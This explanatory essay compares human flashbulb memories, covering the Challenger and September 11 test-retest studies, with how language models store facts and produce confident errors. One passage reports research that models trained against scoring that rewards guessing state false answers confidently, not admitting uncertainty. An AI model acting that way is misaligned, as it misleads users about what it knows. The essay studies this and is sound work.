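# Confident but Reconstructed Recall: Language Models Compared with Human Flashbulb Memories

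## Flashbulb memories and what language models store

A flashbulb memory is a lasting, vivid memory of the circumstances in which someone learned of a striking public event, such as where they were when they heard of a president's assassination, who told them, and what they were doing. People hold these memories with great confidence, which psychologists at first took as a sign of accuracy. Later surveys put the same questions to the same people months or years apart and found that many of the details change. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give fluent and assured accounts of famous events, and some of what they say is false. No published study appears to have applied this survey design to a language model. How far human and model recall can be compared depends first on what each stores.

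### Brown and Kulik's study

Psychologists studied flashbulb memories before the term existed. Craik and Jacob, in *What Are Flashbulb Memories?*, describe an 1899 study in which the psychologist F. W. Colegrove asked people to recall hearing about Abraham Lincoln's assassination 33 years earlier. The participants reported where they had been and small details of the occasion with great confidence.

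In 1977 Roger Brown and James Kulik studied the same question using the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and named the phenomenon "flashbulb memory." They asked people whether they remembered the circumstances in which they first heard about the assassination and eight other public events, most of them killings or attempted killings of public figures, including the assassination of Martin Luther King. They concluded that there was "hardly a man now alive" who could not recall the circumstances in which he heard about Kennedy.

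People quickly forget most occasions when they hear a piece of news. To explain why they remember a few, Brown and Kulik proposed a special mechanism in the brain, which they called "Now Print" after an earlier idea of the neurophysiologist Robert Livingston. An event triggers the mechanism if it is surprising enough and has large enough consequences for the person who hears of it. The mechanism then fixes in memory whatever the person was experiencing at that moment, relevant or not, much as a flash photograph captures whatever is in front of the camera. On this account, people retell the story often because the memory is already strong.

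Brown and Kulik did not take the photograph quite literally. Curci and Conway, in *Playing the Flashbulb Memory Game*, point out that the two men reported gaps and inaccuracies in their own memories of the Kennedy assassination, and that they described a flashbulb memory as "only somewhat indiscriminate" and "very far from complete". A plain yes or no therefore seemed to them too crude a measure, and they went on to count what each account contained. Talarico (2023), in *Flashbulb Memory*, lists the features, which Brown and Kulik called canonical categories:

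- the place where the person heard the news
- what the person was doing at the time
- the informant, meaning whoever or whatever delivered the news
- the person's own emotions, and those of other people present
- what the person did straight afterwards

Some of these categories are more typical than others. Talarico notes that when Kızılöz and Tekcan repeated the exercise in 2013, more than half of their participants mentioned the place, the activity and the source, and no other category reached that level.

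Counting features shows only what is missing from an account. Brown and Kulik could record an error of omission, such as "I don't remember who told me," but if someone made an error of commission by naming the wrong informant, the account looked complete in their data. In *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory*, Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) say the main limitation of the 1977 work is that it did not assess errors of commission.

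The psychologist Ulric Neisser supplied a well-known example from his own life. He remembered listening to a baseball game on the radio when an announcer broke in with news of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The attack came on December 7, 1941, and the baseball season had ended on October 6. Neisser's account had an activity, a source and plenty of detail, so it would have scored well on Brown and Kulik's count. It took a calendar to show that something in it was wrong. (He later accepted that he had probably been listening to football.)

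The early studies did not check people's accounts against an outside record or an earlier account by the same person, so the researchers could judge them only by how compelling they were. People gave their accounts in detail and with conviction, and the researchers believed them, which Talarico finds ironic. Anyone who reads a chatbot's account of something they know little about is in much the same position.

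Psychologists have since largely given up the idea that a special mechanism makes these memories more accurate than others. Surprise isn't necessary, since people also form flashbulb memories of events they expected, such as the moon landing or a royal wedding. Talarico's current definition still includes durability, vividness and confidence, but no longer includes accuracy.

### Hearing the news and knowing the facts

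A person who says "I heard it on the radio" about September 11, 2001 is reporting a flashbulb memory, which is always a memory of the occasion on which the person heard the news. Hirst and colleagues call that occasion the reception event. "There were four planes" reports an event memory, a memory for facts about the public event itself. Hirst and colleagues asked about both kinds of memory when they surveyed people across the United States within a week of the attack.

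People who were in the middle of a disaster therefore do not have flashbulb memories of it in this sense. In Talarico's example, someone who lived through an earthquake will probably remember it vividly for life, as ordinary theories of memory predict. The puzzle is why a person many miles away, who only heard about the earthquake, can have a memory of hearing about it that is just as durable and confident.

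The distinction affects much of the comparison with language models, starting with what researchers can check. They can compare "there were four planes" with the public record, so they can measure the accuracy of event memories. But there is almost never a record of where a particular person was standing when a colleague came in with the news, so researchers have to measure consistency instead, by comparing a later account with the same person's first one. If the two accounts conflict, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree, because the first may already have contained the mistake.

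The kinds of memory also differ in what happens to mistakes. Hirst and colleagues found that, over ten years, people were more likely to correct their errors about the facts of the attack than their inconsistent accounts of hearing the news, which they more often repeated. Newspapers and other people keep restating public facts such as the number of planes, but not personal details such as where someone had breakfast.

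The biggest difference is that a language model has no reception event, a moment when it first heard about the attack. Psychologists divide memory for facts and events into episodic memory, for occasions in a person's own life, and semantic memory, for general knowledge. *Echo* (2025), a paper on giving models something like episodic memory, describes semantic memory as knowledge that does not depend on the context in which someone learned it. For example, most people know that Paris is the capital of France but have no idea when they learned it. Talarico classes the facts of a public event as semantic memory and the flashbulb memory as episodic. A model's knowledge of September 11 resembles only the semantic part. If a model produced a story about where it was that morning, the material would come from the many recollections by other people in its training text.

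So the fair comparison for a model's recall of a famous event is human event memory. This complicates matters, because the best-known results about misplaced confidence concern memories of hearing the news. Those results can suggest what to look for in a model, but they can't replace measurements of the model itself.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software selects one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

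P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Given the text "The number of planes hijacked on September 11 was", a model might give "four" a probability of 0.97 and spread the remaining 0.03 over "three", "five" and everything else (the numbers are invented for illustration). Software that always takes the most probable token will produce "four" every time. Often, though, the software picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a less probable one occasionally appears, and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

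The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are typically billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer's software runs through an enormous amount of text. At each point it compares the model's predictions with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. No one enters rules of grammar or a list of facts. Wright (2026), in an excerpt from a book on AI, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that such a system has a lot of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". The number of planes gets into the weights the same way grammar does, because it makes many sentences about the attack easier to predict.

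After training, a language model keeps its weights but not the text. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model as keeping no record of the specific data behind its training and building each answer from probable sequences of words. This description is generally right but a little too strong, since models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the training text. The weights do not label which document a given fact came from. Researchers have partly traced how a model produces a fact from its weights, and they have found nothing that resembles opening a file.

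Training text also ends at some date, and developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that models may not know about events after that date. OpenAI lists April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable", and gives the end of the training data separately. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but the training data run to July 2025. The dates probably differ because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data collected soon afterwards include only the first reports.

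Many models can also look things up. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, models can use web search as a tool, and an organization's administrator can switch it off. When a model searches, the pages it finds are added to the text in front of it, and it can take its answer from them. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from the "parametric-only" setting, in which the model has only its weights to draw on. The paper adds that text in front of a model does not automatically become part of its long-term memory. A comparison with human recall therefore requires answers that come from the weights alone. Testing a model with web search on measures reading as well, just as it would if a person checked an old newspaper before answering.

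Some developers also attach a separate store to a model, where software logs events with their time, participants and source. This is closer to episodic memory, at least in design. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of such systems, uses psychologists' terms but cautions that they are not evidence that a model's memory is equivalent to a human one. A log of last week's conversations still does not give the model an occasion on which it first heard about September 11.

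### Hallucination and confabulation

A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

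Their explanation begins with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Take a test set in which half the items are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to do the sorting. Kalai and colleagues prove that the two kinds of failure are linked:

rate of errors in generated text ≳ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting

The full inequality has correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text well. No pattern connects a name to a birthday, so a model that has not learned a particular person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It then sorts right dates from wrong ones incorrectly about half the time, and doubling that rate gives a lower bound of about 100% on its error rate when it answers. The result holds even if the training text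 contains no errors. Under a related bound, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

That explains why models make errors, but not why they state them confidently. A model could answer "I don't know", and developers put models through a second stage of training partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score, as it can a student's in a multiple-choice exam. Hallucinations have become less common but still occur, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

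Several writers dislike the word "hallucination" for a language model's errors. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, and an article from the United Nations University argues that a model doesn't perceive reality at all. The alternative is "confabulation", a clinical term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. A psychologist's post (UNLV, 2023) describes confabulations as "ill-grounded or unjustified memories" and argues that the term fits a system that works from statistical relationships among words. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, agrees that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception, and would separate ordinary from delusional confabulation.

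"Hallucination" remains the standard term. "Confabulation" is probably better, but it assumes that a model's errors are of the same kind as human errors of memory. Hinton thinks they are, and has said that people confabulate all the time. The cognitive scientist Marcus calls Hinton's attack misguided in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. Another comparison is with a student taking an exam, but a student who bluffs knows it is a bluff, whereas Neisser sincerely believed his memory of a baseball game. A wrong date in a model's output doesn't show which of these the error resembles, if either.

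Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic implies that the facts most at risk of error are those that appear only once in the training text. The number of planes on September 11 appears in countless documents, but some obscure details of a famous event may be as rare as a stranger's birthday. Heavy coverage also brings in early reports that turned out to be wrong, dramatizations, and accounts of similar events, all in much the same vocabulary. A model might still assign high probabilities to the facts that everyone repeats and lower ones to the rest. Or the familiarity of the subject might raise its confidence in every detail, including those it has wrong.

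## What repeated surveys of the same people found

Neisser published his memory of Pearl Harbor in 1982. Besides the baseball game, he remembered sitting in the living room of a house where his family lived for only one year, on the day before his thirteenth birthday, and rushing upstairs to tell his mother after the announcement. Scientific American quotes him as saying that he didn't confront the memory's "inherent absurdity" until about forty years after the attack.

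The psychologists Charles Thompson and Thaddeus Cowan defended Neisser's memory in 1986. They suggested that he had been listening to a football game between two teams that had the same names as famous baseball teams. If so, he remembered a real broadcast and a real interruption, and got only the sport wrong. Neisser agreed about the football but did not think the mistake was small. He was a baseball fan and found football uninteresting. He thought that swapping the sports had given him a role that suited him better, doing "the quintessentially American thing" when his country was attacked.

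Researchers can occasionally check a whole group's memories against an official record, as the sports calendar was used to check Neisser's. Berntsen and Thomsen asked elderly Danes about the weather on the day Germany invaded Denmark in the Second World War, 63 years earlier, and on the day of the liberation. According to Talarico, the Danes remembered the invasion as colder and rainier than it was, and the liberation as warmer and sunnier. Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, in *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11*, describe the same people as remembering the weather accurately, so the bias was probably small. Weather records can't be used to check personal details, such as who told each person the news.

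### The test-retest method

For details like that, researchers use the test-retest method. They ask people how they heard the news as soon as possible after the event, ask the same people again months or years later, and measure how closely the answers match. *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) credits Neisser with proposing the method. Unlike Brown and Kulik's count of features, it can catch errors of commission, in which people report details that are wrong.

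Researchers usually presume that the later of two conflicting accounts is wrong, because people forget more as time passes. But someone who was confused at first might later work out what happened, which would lower their consistency score even though their later account was correct. Consistency scores can therefore understate accuracy as well as overstate it, and researchers can rarely tell which.

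People surveyed repeatedly may remember the first questionnaire instead of the event and repeat what they wrote, although Hirst and colleagues cite evidence that the number of retests makes no apparent difference to consistency. The first survey also has to come soon after the event. Most studies suggest that a week or so is soon enough, but some researchers want an account within a day or two.

### The Challenger study

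The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. About 23 hours later, 106 undergraduates in a psychology class at Emory University filled in a questionnaire about how they had heard the news. In the fall of 1988, about 32 months after the explosion, 44 of them were still at Emory and answered nearly the same questions again. Forty of those 44 came back the following spring for an interview.

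Neisser and Nicole Harsch published the results in 1992 in *Phantom flashbulbs*, a chapter in a book that Winograd and Neisser edited. It begins with two accounts by a student they call RT. In the first, she was in a religion class when some people walked in talking about the explosion, and she went to her room afterwards to watch the coverage. In the second, from 1988, she was in her dorm room watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on. She rated her confidence in the second account 5 out of 5 for how she heard, where she was, what she was doing, who was with her and how she felt.

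Few accounts changed as completely as RT's, and most were partly right. Neisser and Harsch first tried to give each one a single overall grade, but the grades proved unreliable. They then compared the accounts detail by detail. Place, activity and informant each earned 2 points if they matched the first account, 1 if they differed slightly or were too vague to judge, and 0 if they were completely different. Time of day and other people present counted for less:

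score (0 to 7) = place + activity + informant + 1 bonus point if time and others present earned at least 3 of their 4 points

The marking was lenient. ABC and NBC news flashes counted as the same informant, and a student who named the wrong friend still received a point. Neisser's own memory of a baseball game would probably have earned 1 of the 2 points for activity.

The mean score was 2.95 out of 7. Three students scored 7 and four scored 6, while fifteen scored 0 or 1. Craik and Jacoby say that eleven of 40 participants scored 0, but Harsch's thesis shows that the mean comes from the 44 who answered the 1988 questionnaire, and that 40 is the number she interviewed later. Eleven zeros would be exactly a quarter of the 44.

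Confidence was high throughout, averaging 4.17 out of 5 on the 1988 questionnaire and 5.28 out of 7 at the interview. Harsch reports no significant relation between confidence and agreement with the first account. The correlation at the interview was .29 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 40 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relation, so it is safer to describe confidence and agreement as weakly related at best than as unrelated.

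Students who told the same story in 1988 and 1989 were more confident in it, with a correlation of about .55, whether or not it matched what they had written the day after the explosion. Students with sharper mental pictures were also more confident, but their pictures matched their first accounts no better than other students' did.

On the day after the explosion, 21% of the students said they had learned of it from television. By 1988, 45% said so, probably because some remembered a later broadcast as the first news.

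At the interview, Harsch tried to bring the original memories back. She asked the students to imagine themselves back in the scene and their mood at the time, to tell the story backwards, and to imagine other ways they might have heard the news. She then asked each of them a pointed question, such as whether they could have been at Emory rather than at home. Finally, she showed them the accounts they had written in 1986. One student said, "God, I don't remember having a radio!" Nobody whose story had changed claimed to remember the original version, even after seeing it in their own handwriting.

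Many students preferred their new version to the one they had written in 1986. One suggested that he must have filled in the 1986 questionnaire in a hurry and got it wrong. Neisser and Harsch trusted the questionnaire, and they were very likely right to, but the student had identified the method's weak point. There was no recording of that morning, so the questionnaire was only the more reliable of two accounts. At least these students were not just repeating their first answers, because by 1988 only 11 of the 44 remembered having written any.

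### A comparison with ordinary memories

Neisser and Harsch suspected that flashbulb memories might be less reliable than other vivid and confident memories. Brown and Kulik had argued the opposite, but neither pair had compared flashbulb memories with other memories. Talarico and Rubin (2003) made that comparison in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*.

On September 12, 2001, researchers asked 54 Duke University students how they had heard about the previous day's attacks. They also asked each student to describe an everyday event from the preceding few days, such as a party, a sports game or an evening of studying, and to give it a two- or three-word label that would later serve as a cue. They randomly divided the students into three groups of 18 and retested one group after 7 days, one after 42 and one after 224.

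Talarico and Rubin broke each student's accounts into details and compared them. If a student first wrote that "a friend" was there and later wrote "Sue," they counted the detail as consistent, since Sue could be the friend. They counted "Mike" followed by "Sue" as inconsistent. The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed the event had happened the way they remembered it and whether anyone could persuade them that they were wrong. Talarico and Rubin reversed the second rating and averaged it with the first to measure belief.

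As the delay grew, the students gave fewer consistent details and more inconsistent ones, at about the same rate for both kinds of memory. The statistic testing whether consistent details declined by different amounts was 0.45, where chance alone would produce about 1. The students became less sure of their everyday memories but stayed just as sure of their memories of September 11 (the same statistic for belief was 8.29). Ratings of vividness and of the feeling of reliving the moment followed the same pattern.

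People can evidently sense when a memory is slipping, because these students did so for their parties and study sessions, but they didn't for the attacks. The students who had the strongest physical reactions on September 12, such as a pounding heart or a knotted stomach, were later more confident in their memories of the news, but their accounts were no more consistent.

With only 18 students at each delay, the study could have missed a slight advantage for either kind of memory. The students also picked their own everyday events, which favors memorable ones. Still, the result counts against both earlier positions. Flashbulb memories appear to be neither much better nor much worse than ordinary memories of the same age, except in how sure people are of them.

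### Ten years of September 11

Hirst and colleagues followed people for almost ten years, while Talarico and Rubin's longest delay was just over seven months. Hirst and colleagues handed out their first survey in several American cities between September 17 and 21, 2001, and sent follow-ups 11, 35 and 119 months after the September 11 attacks, each about a month before an anniversary. The figure of 25 months for the second follow-up in the paper's abstract is a misprint. Of the 2,117 people who returned the first survey, 202 answered all four.

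Nearly three-quarters of those 202 people were women, and two-thirds placed themselves on the political left, so they were not typical of Americans. People who had suffered some loss or inconvenience in the attack were more likely to stay in the study. The first accounts were less fresh than the ones from Duke, because people had a week to return the survey, and some may have filled it in more than two weeks after the attack. Any details that changed before people filled in that survey would not show up as inconsistencies.

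The survey asked six questions about hearing the news:

- how the person first learned of the attack
- where they were
- what they were doing
- how they felt when they first became aware of it
- who was the first person they communicated with about it
- what they were doing immediately before

Each later answer scored 1 if it fell into the same category as the first answer and 0 if it did not. The average was .63 after 11 months, so people contradicted their first account on a little over a third of the questions. It fell to .56 by 35 months and was .59 at 119 months, too small a rise to be meaningful. Most of the forgetting therefore happened within the first year, and hardly any in the last seven years.

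Almost nobody said they had forgotten. In year ten, 99.5% answered at least five of the six questions, so by Brown and Kulik's original criterion practically everyone would still have had a flashbulb memory. But only 23.8% had one inconsistency or none.

The researchers asked half the people they contacted how confident they were in each answer, and the other half how well they expected to remember it in future. The confidence results for year ten therefore come from 92 of the 202. Average confidence stayed above 4 on a 5-point scale in every follow-up. In year ten, the correlation between confidence and consistency was .07, close to zero.

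The .07 correlation may be low partly because people's confidence ratings varied so little. In year ten, nearly 87% of people averaged 4 or higher. Hirst and colleagues also averaged each person's six ratings before comparing them with that person's consistency, so the correlation shows that confident people were hardly more consistent than less confident people. It doesn't show whether a given person was more confident in the answers they had kept the same than in the ones they had changed. That comparison within one person is more useful for studying language models, because researchers usually compare a model's confidence with its accuracy one answer at a time.

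These figures can't be used to measure calibration, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a claim to be right 80% of the time. But people did feel sure even though they changed about two answers in five.

Hirst and colleagues found that none of the factors they tested predicted who stayed consistent. They tested emotional intensity, attention to the news, conversations about the attack, living in New York, and personal loss or inconvenience.

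### What people remembered about the attack itself

The same surveys also asked about the facts of September 11. Hirst and colleagues separated central facts, which people almost always include when they tell the story, from peripheral facts, which they often leave out. To check this division, they had 50 online workers rate how critical each fact was to any account of the attack, from 1 to 7. The crash sites and the number of planes, both central, averaged 6.46 and 5.59. President Bush's location at the time and the names of the airlines, both peripheral, averaged 4.12 and 3.69.

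The table gives the 202 people's average accuracy score for each fact, where 1 is perfect. For the crash sites and airlines, people earned part of a point for each correct name and lost a smaller part for each wrong one.

| Fact | First survey | 11 months | 35 months | 119 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planes | .95 | .89 | .86 | .88 |
| Crash sites | .95 | .94 | .90 | .89 |
| President Bush's location | .90 | .60 | .85 | .83 |
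| Names of the airlines | .88 | .75 | .59 | .56 |

People remembered the central facts of the September 11 attacks for ten years. They steadily forgot which airlines were involved. In the first year they also forgot where Bush was during the attack, but most of them later answered correctly again. Three months before the 35-month survey, Michael Moore released *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a documentary with a long shot of Bush just after an aide told him about the attack. Among people who saw the film, accuracy about Bush's location rose from .59 to .90. It also rose among those who hadn't seen it, from .62 to .80, probably because news programs replayed the scene and people talked about it.

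A second film, *United 93*, came out in 2006 and had a narrower effect. Between the third and fourth surveys, the share of its viewers who named United as one of the airlines rose from .59 to .76, while the share among everyone else barely changed. Only 29 participants had seen this film, and the rise among them fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also chose which films to watch. The evidence for an effect of *Fahrenheit 9/11* is stronger, since its viewers and non-viewers had scored about the same before it came out.

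People who paid more attention to the news and talked more about the event remembered the facts slightly better. In year ten, memory for the facts correlated .16 with attention to the news and .20 with conversation. Neither was associated with more consistent accounts of hearing the news.

The confidence question followed only the six questions about hearing the news, so the surveys did not measure confidence in these facts. Craik and Jacoby write that people's confidence in event memories declined over the ten years, but Hirst and colleagues report no such result. Craik and Jacoby may have been thinking of everyday memories, for which Talarico and Rubin did find a decline.

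The ten-year study reports how accurately people remembered the facts of September 11, but it reports confidence only for their memories of hearing the news. It therefore can't show whether someone who names the wrong airline is as sure of it as RT was that she had learned the news from television. This is a serious gap for any comparison with language models, because a model's recall of September 11 resembles human memory for the facts of the event.

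### Which errors people repeated

An average can stay level while individual answers keep changing, so Hirst and colleagues also tracked individual errors. For each answer about hearing the news that had become inconsistent by 11 months, they checked whether the person repeated it at 35 months, returned to the original version or wrote something new.

People repeated their errors more often than they corrected them, by between 4 and 26 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. Among errors they had already repeated once, the gap by year ten was between 33 and 65 points. One participant first wrote that she had been in the kitchen making breakfast. Eleven months later she wrote that she had been in her dorm room folding laundry. At 35 months she said she had been ironing in the dorm room, and she gave the same answer in year ten. Another first reported learning of the attack from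 the *Today* show, but in all three later surveys she said a girl in her dorm had come into her room and told her.

The Challenger students' accounts had similarly stabilized. Harsch found that 32 of the 40 students she interviewed received exactly the same score as six months earlier. By then, whether a student's story matched their first account made little difference to whether they kept it.

Errors about central facts of the attack went the other way. Of the people who gave the wrong number of planes in the first survey, 60% had it right 11 months later, and of those who were wrong at 11 months, 88% were right at 35 months. These percentages rest on few people, since only about ten of the 202 were wrong to begin with. Larger numbers got Bush's location wrong, and their answers show more clearly what drives correction:

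| Wrong answers about Bush's location | Repeated in the next survey | Corrected in the next survey |
|---|---|---|
| First survey to 11 months | 46% | 11% |
| 11 to 35 months (*Fahrenheit 9/11* released) | 31% | 65% |
| 35 to 119 months | 47% | 32% |

Without the film, people repeated their mistakes about this public fact, much as they did about their own whereabouts. Hirst and colleagues conclude that errors persist when no outside source corrects them. A friend who was there when someone heard the news might correct that person's memory of the circumstances, but the surveys could not detect this.

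### Studies with different results

People in Britain seem to have remembered very well how they heard about Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's resignation in 1990. Conway and colleagues (1994) scored their memories on five attributes and found that 85.6% had an exact memory for all but one of them. For September 11, only 30.2% did about as well after 11 months, with no more than one inconsistency across six attributes. Hirst and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference, including different questions, different scoring, and something exceptional about the resignation itself, but no one has shown which is right.

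Differences in scoring don't explain all the variation between studies. Kvavilashvili and colleagues used Neisser and Harsch's 7-point scale for memories of September 11 and found an average of about 5 after three years, far above the 2.95 in the Challenger study after a slightly shorter delay. The Challenger study is the best known in the field, but its participants were unusually inconsistent, so treating its results as typical of flashbulb memories overstates how much people's accounts change.

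Mothers who learned that their child had a visual impairment gave even more consistent accounts. *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment* reports two interviews with them, ten years apart. In the second interview, 53.3% described how they had received the diagnosis in exactly the same words, and most of the others kept the meaning but changed the words. This was private news that altered the mothers' own lives, so it falls outside the usual definition of a flashbulb memory, but the result counts against any general claim that memories of hearing important news must drift.

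Schmolck, Buffalo and Squire (2000) found the opposite in people's memories of hearing the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial. Hirst and colleagues report that after 15 months, a little under 40% of the memories had no distortion and about 10% had a major one. After 32 months, about 20% had no distortion and more than 40% had a major one. These results suggest that people keep altering their memories well after the first year, and that the alterations get worse.

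The September 11 surveys found no such decline. Hirst and colleagues point out that diary studies of ordinary memories also show rapid forgetting in the first year and slower forgetting afterwards, which would make the Simpson results the exception. That interpretation seems better, although most of the September 11 evidence concerns a single event that the news media covered again every year. People may have had fewer occasions to recall how they heard the Simpson verdict.

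These studies differ on how much people forget and how quickly, but their findings on confidence are more consistent. When researchers retested people's memories of hearing shocking public news, such as the Challenger explosion and the September 11 attacks, and asked how sure they were, confidence stayed high while the accounts changed.

More recent work has measured confidence in finer detail. The Spanish government declared a state of alarm over COVID-19 on March 14, 2020. In *Flashbulb memories for the declaration of the COVID-19 alarm state*, Aizpurua Sanz, Migueles Seco and Unibaso-Markaida (2025) asked 112 people how they had heard the news, with separate questions about details such as who told them, the weather and what they were wearing. Participants rated their confidence in each of these answers from 1 to 7. With a retest, these ratings could show whether people are more confident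 in the details they keep than in the ones they change. But the researchers surveyed people only once, between April 16 and May 12, so they could measure how detailed and confident the accounts were but not how consistent. Even if they retested the same people now, the first accounts would be a poor baseline, because the earliest came more than a month after the announcement.

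## How people and models rebuild an account

RT, the student whose memory of hearing the Challenger news moved from a religion class to her dorm room, did what psychologists call reconstruction. Reconstruction means producing an account from partial traces and general knowledge instead of retrieving a stored record. RT was almost certainly not lying in 1988, and her top confidence ratings suggest that she wasn't guessing either. A reconstructed account can still be accurate, since the term describes only how a person arrives at it.

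Liars know their account is false, and people who guess know they are filling a gap with something likely. People who reconstruct a memory are aware of neither, because reconstructing feels to them like remembering. Verbatim recall, such as singing a national anthem, reproduces a fixed sequence of words and relies little on general knowledge.

In a telephone survey of a representative sample of Americans, reported in *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, Simons and Chabris (2011) found that 63% agreed that memory works like a video camera, and 37% thought the testimony of one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict a defendant. If memory did work that way, anyone whose story changed would have to be making something up. Simons and Chabris say that the media do confuse innocent distortion with deceit.

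### Bartlett's story experiments

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the classic case for reconstruction in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In his best-known experiment, people in Cambridge read the Native American folktale "The War of the Ghosts" and wrote it down from memory, first after about 15 minutes and then at longer intervals. Their versions became shorter and more like an English story. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and readers tended to leave out the supernatural parts, which had puzzled them, or to give those parts an ordinary explanation.

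The fishing came from the readers' general knowledge of what young men do at a river. Bartlett called such organized knowledge a schema. *Toward a Psychology of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat, Goldsmith and Pansky, 2000) quotes his conclusion that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction or construction" rather than the revival of fixed traces. Koriat and colleagues also note earlier evidence from the late nineteenth century, when people who drew shapes from memory lost details, substituted new ones and made the shapes look more like familiar objects.

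Bartlett's view also changed what researchers measure. Koriat and colleagues contrast it with the "storehouse" view, in which an experimenter gives people a list of items and counts how many they recall, largely ignoring wrong additions. A researcher who follows Bartlett starts from what the person reports and asks how much of it matches the event. When Brown and Kulik counted features, they also largely ignored wrong additions.

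Bartlett could compare his readers' versions with the original story, whereas researchers studying flashbulb memories almost never have an original record to compare with. But his readers' versions don't show what the readers believed. A reader who wrote "fishing" might have remembered the story that way, or might have known that the detail was gone and put in something suitable.

### Mistaking the source

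In 1993 Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay proposed an account of source monitoring, which is how people judge where a remembered detail came from, such as experience, television or conversation. They argued that people infer the source from what the memory is like, because memories don't carry labels naming their source. People tend to conclude that they were there if the memory has clear sights and sounds and a definite place, and that they imagined it if it consists mostly of their own thoughts. This usually works, but it fails when a memory from one source has the qualities of another.

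The Challenger students who wrongly named television as their first source fit this account. Talarico points out that nearly everyone eventually watched the footage, and that its graphic images of the explosion were much more striking than a conversation in which someone passed on the news. These students probably made a time-slice error, which means they remembered a later occasion of hearing the news as the first one.

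High confidence is the main reason to think that people are mistaking a source rather than knowingly filling gaps. Someone who fills a gap on purpose should be less sure of the result, and Hirst and colleagues argue that people with inconsistent accounts are too confident to be doing this. (Johnson co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent endorsement of her theory.) The everyday memories that Talarico and Rubin collected support the argument, since the students did become less sure of those.

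The argument is limited, though, because a confidence rating shows only what someone believes on the day of the survey. RT might have guessed at some point in 1987, repeated the guess to friends, and by 1988 remembered it as something that had happened. That would still be a source error, since she would have mistaken her own guess for an experience, but it would have begun as gap-filling. Surveys a year or more apart can't show whether an error began this way.

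### What makes people confident

Studies disagree about how closely confidence follows consistency. In *Predicting confidence in flashbulb memories*, Day and Ross (2013) list results ranging from a strong relation in memories of the O. J. Simpson verdict to no relation in the Challenger study. They conclude that the relation is positive but modest on average. Much of people's confidence must therefore come from something other than consistency.

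Day and Ross studied how people remembered hearing about Michael Jackson's death on June 25, 2009. Three to five days after he died, 135 volunteers answered seven questions about how they had heard the news. They also rated how surprised and upset they had been and how attached they felt to Jackson. About 18 and a half months later, 75 of them answered the seven questions again and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. Two coders gave each pair of answers 0, 1 or 2 points for agreement. On average, people earned 55% of the possible points and rated their confidence at 4.92.

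The table shows how strongly the answers from the first survey correlated with confidence and consistency in the second.

| First survey | Correlation with later confidence | Correlation with later consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to Jackson | .43 | .10 |
| Surprise | .45 | .22 |
| Emotional intensity | .44 | .17 |
| Rehearsal | .60 | .10 |
| Own forecast of how well they would remember | .51 | .24 |

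Confidence and consistency had a correlation of .32. Day and Ross then fitted a statistical model in which attachment leads to surprise, emotion and rehearsal, and rehearsal leads to confidence. The model fitted the data well. Rehearsal and consistency each predicted confidence directly, while attachment predicted it only through people's reactions to the news. Surprise was the only reaction that predicted consistency.

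Rehearsal had the strongest link with confidence and almost none with consistency. But the questions about rehearsal covered how much people had thought and talked about Jackson's death, how many people they had talked to, and how many news stories they had seen. They did not cover whether people had gone back over where they were when they heard. So people with more exposure to the event were more confident in their memory of hearing about it, which the news coverage could not have confirmed. Day and Ross suggest that people may also assume they remember important events well, which would explain why people's forecasts predicted their confidence better than their consistency.

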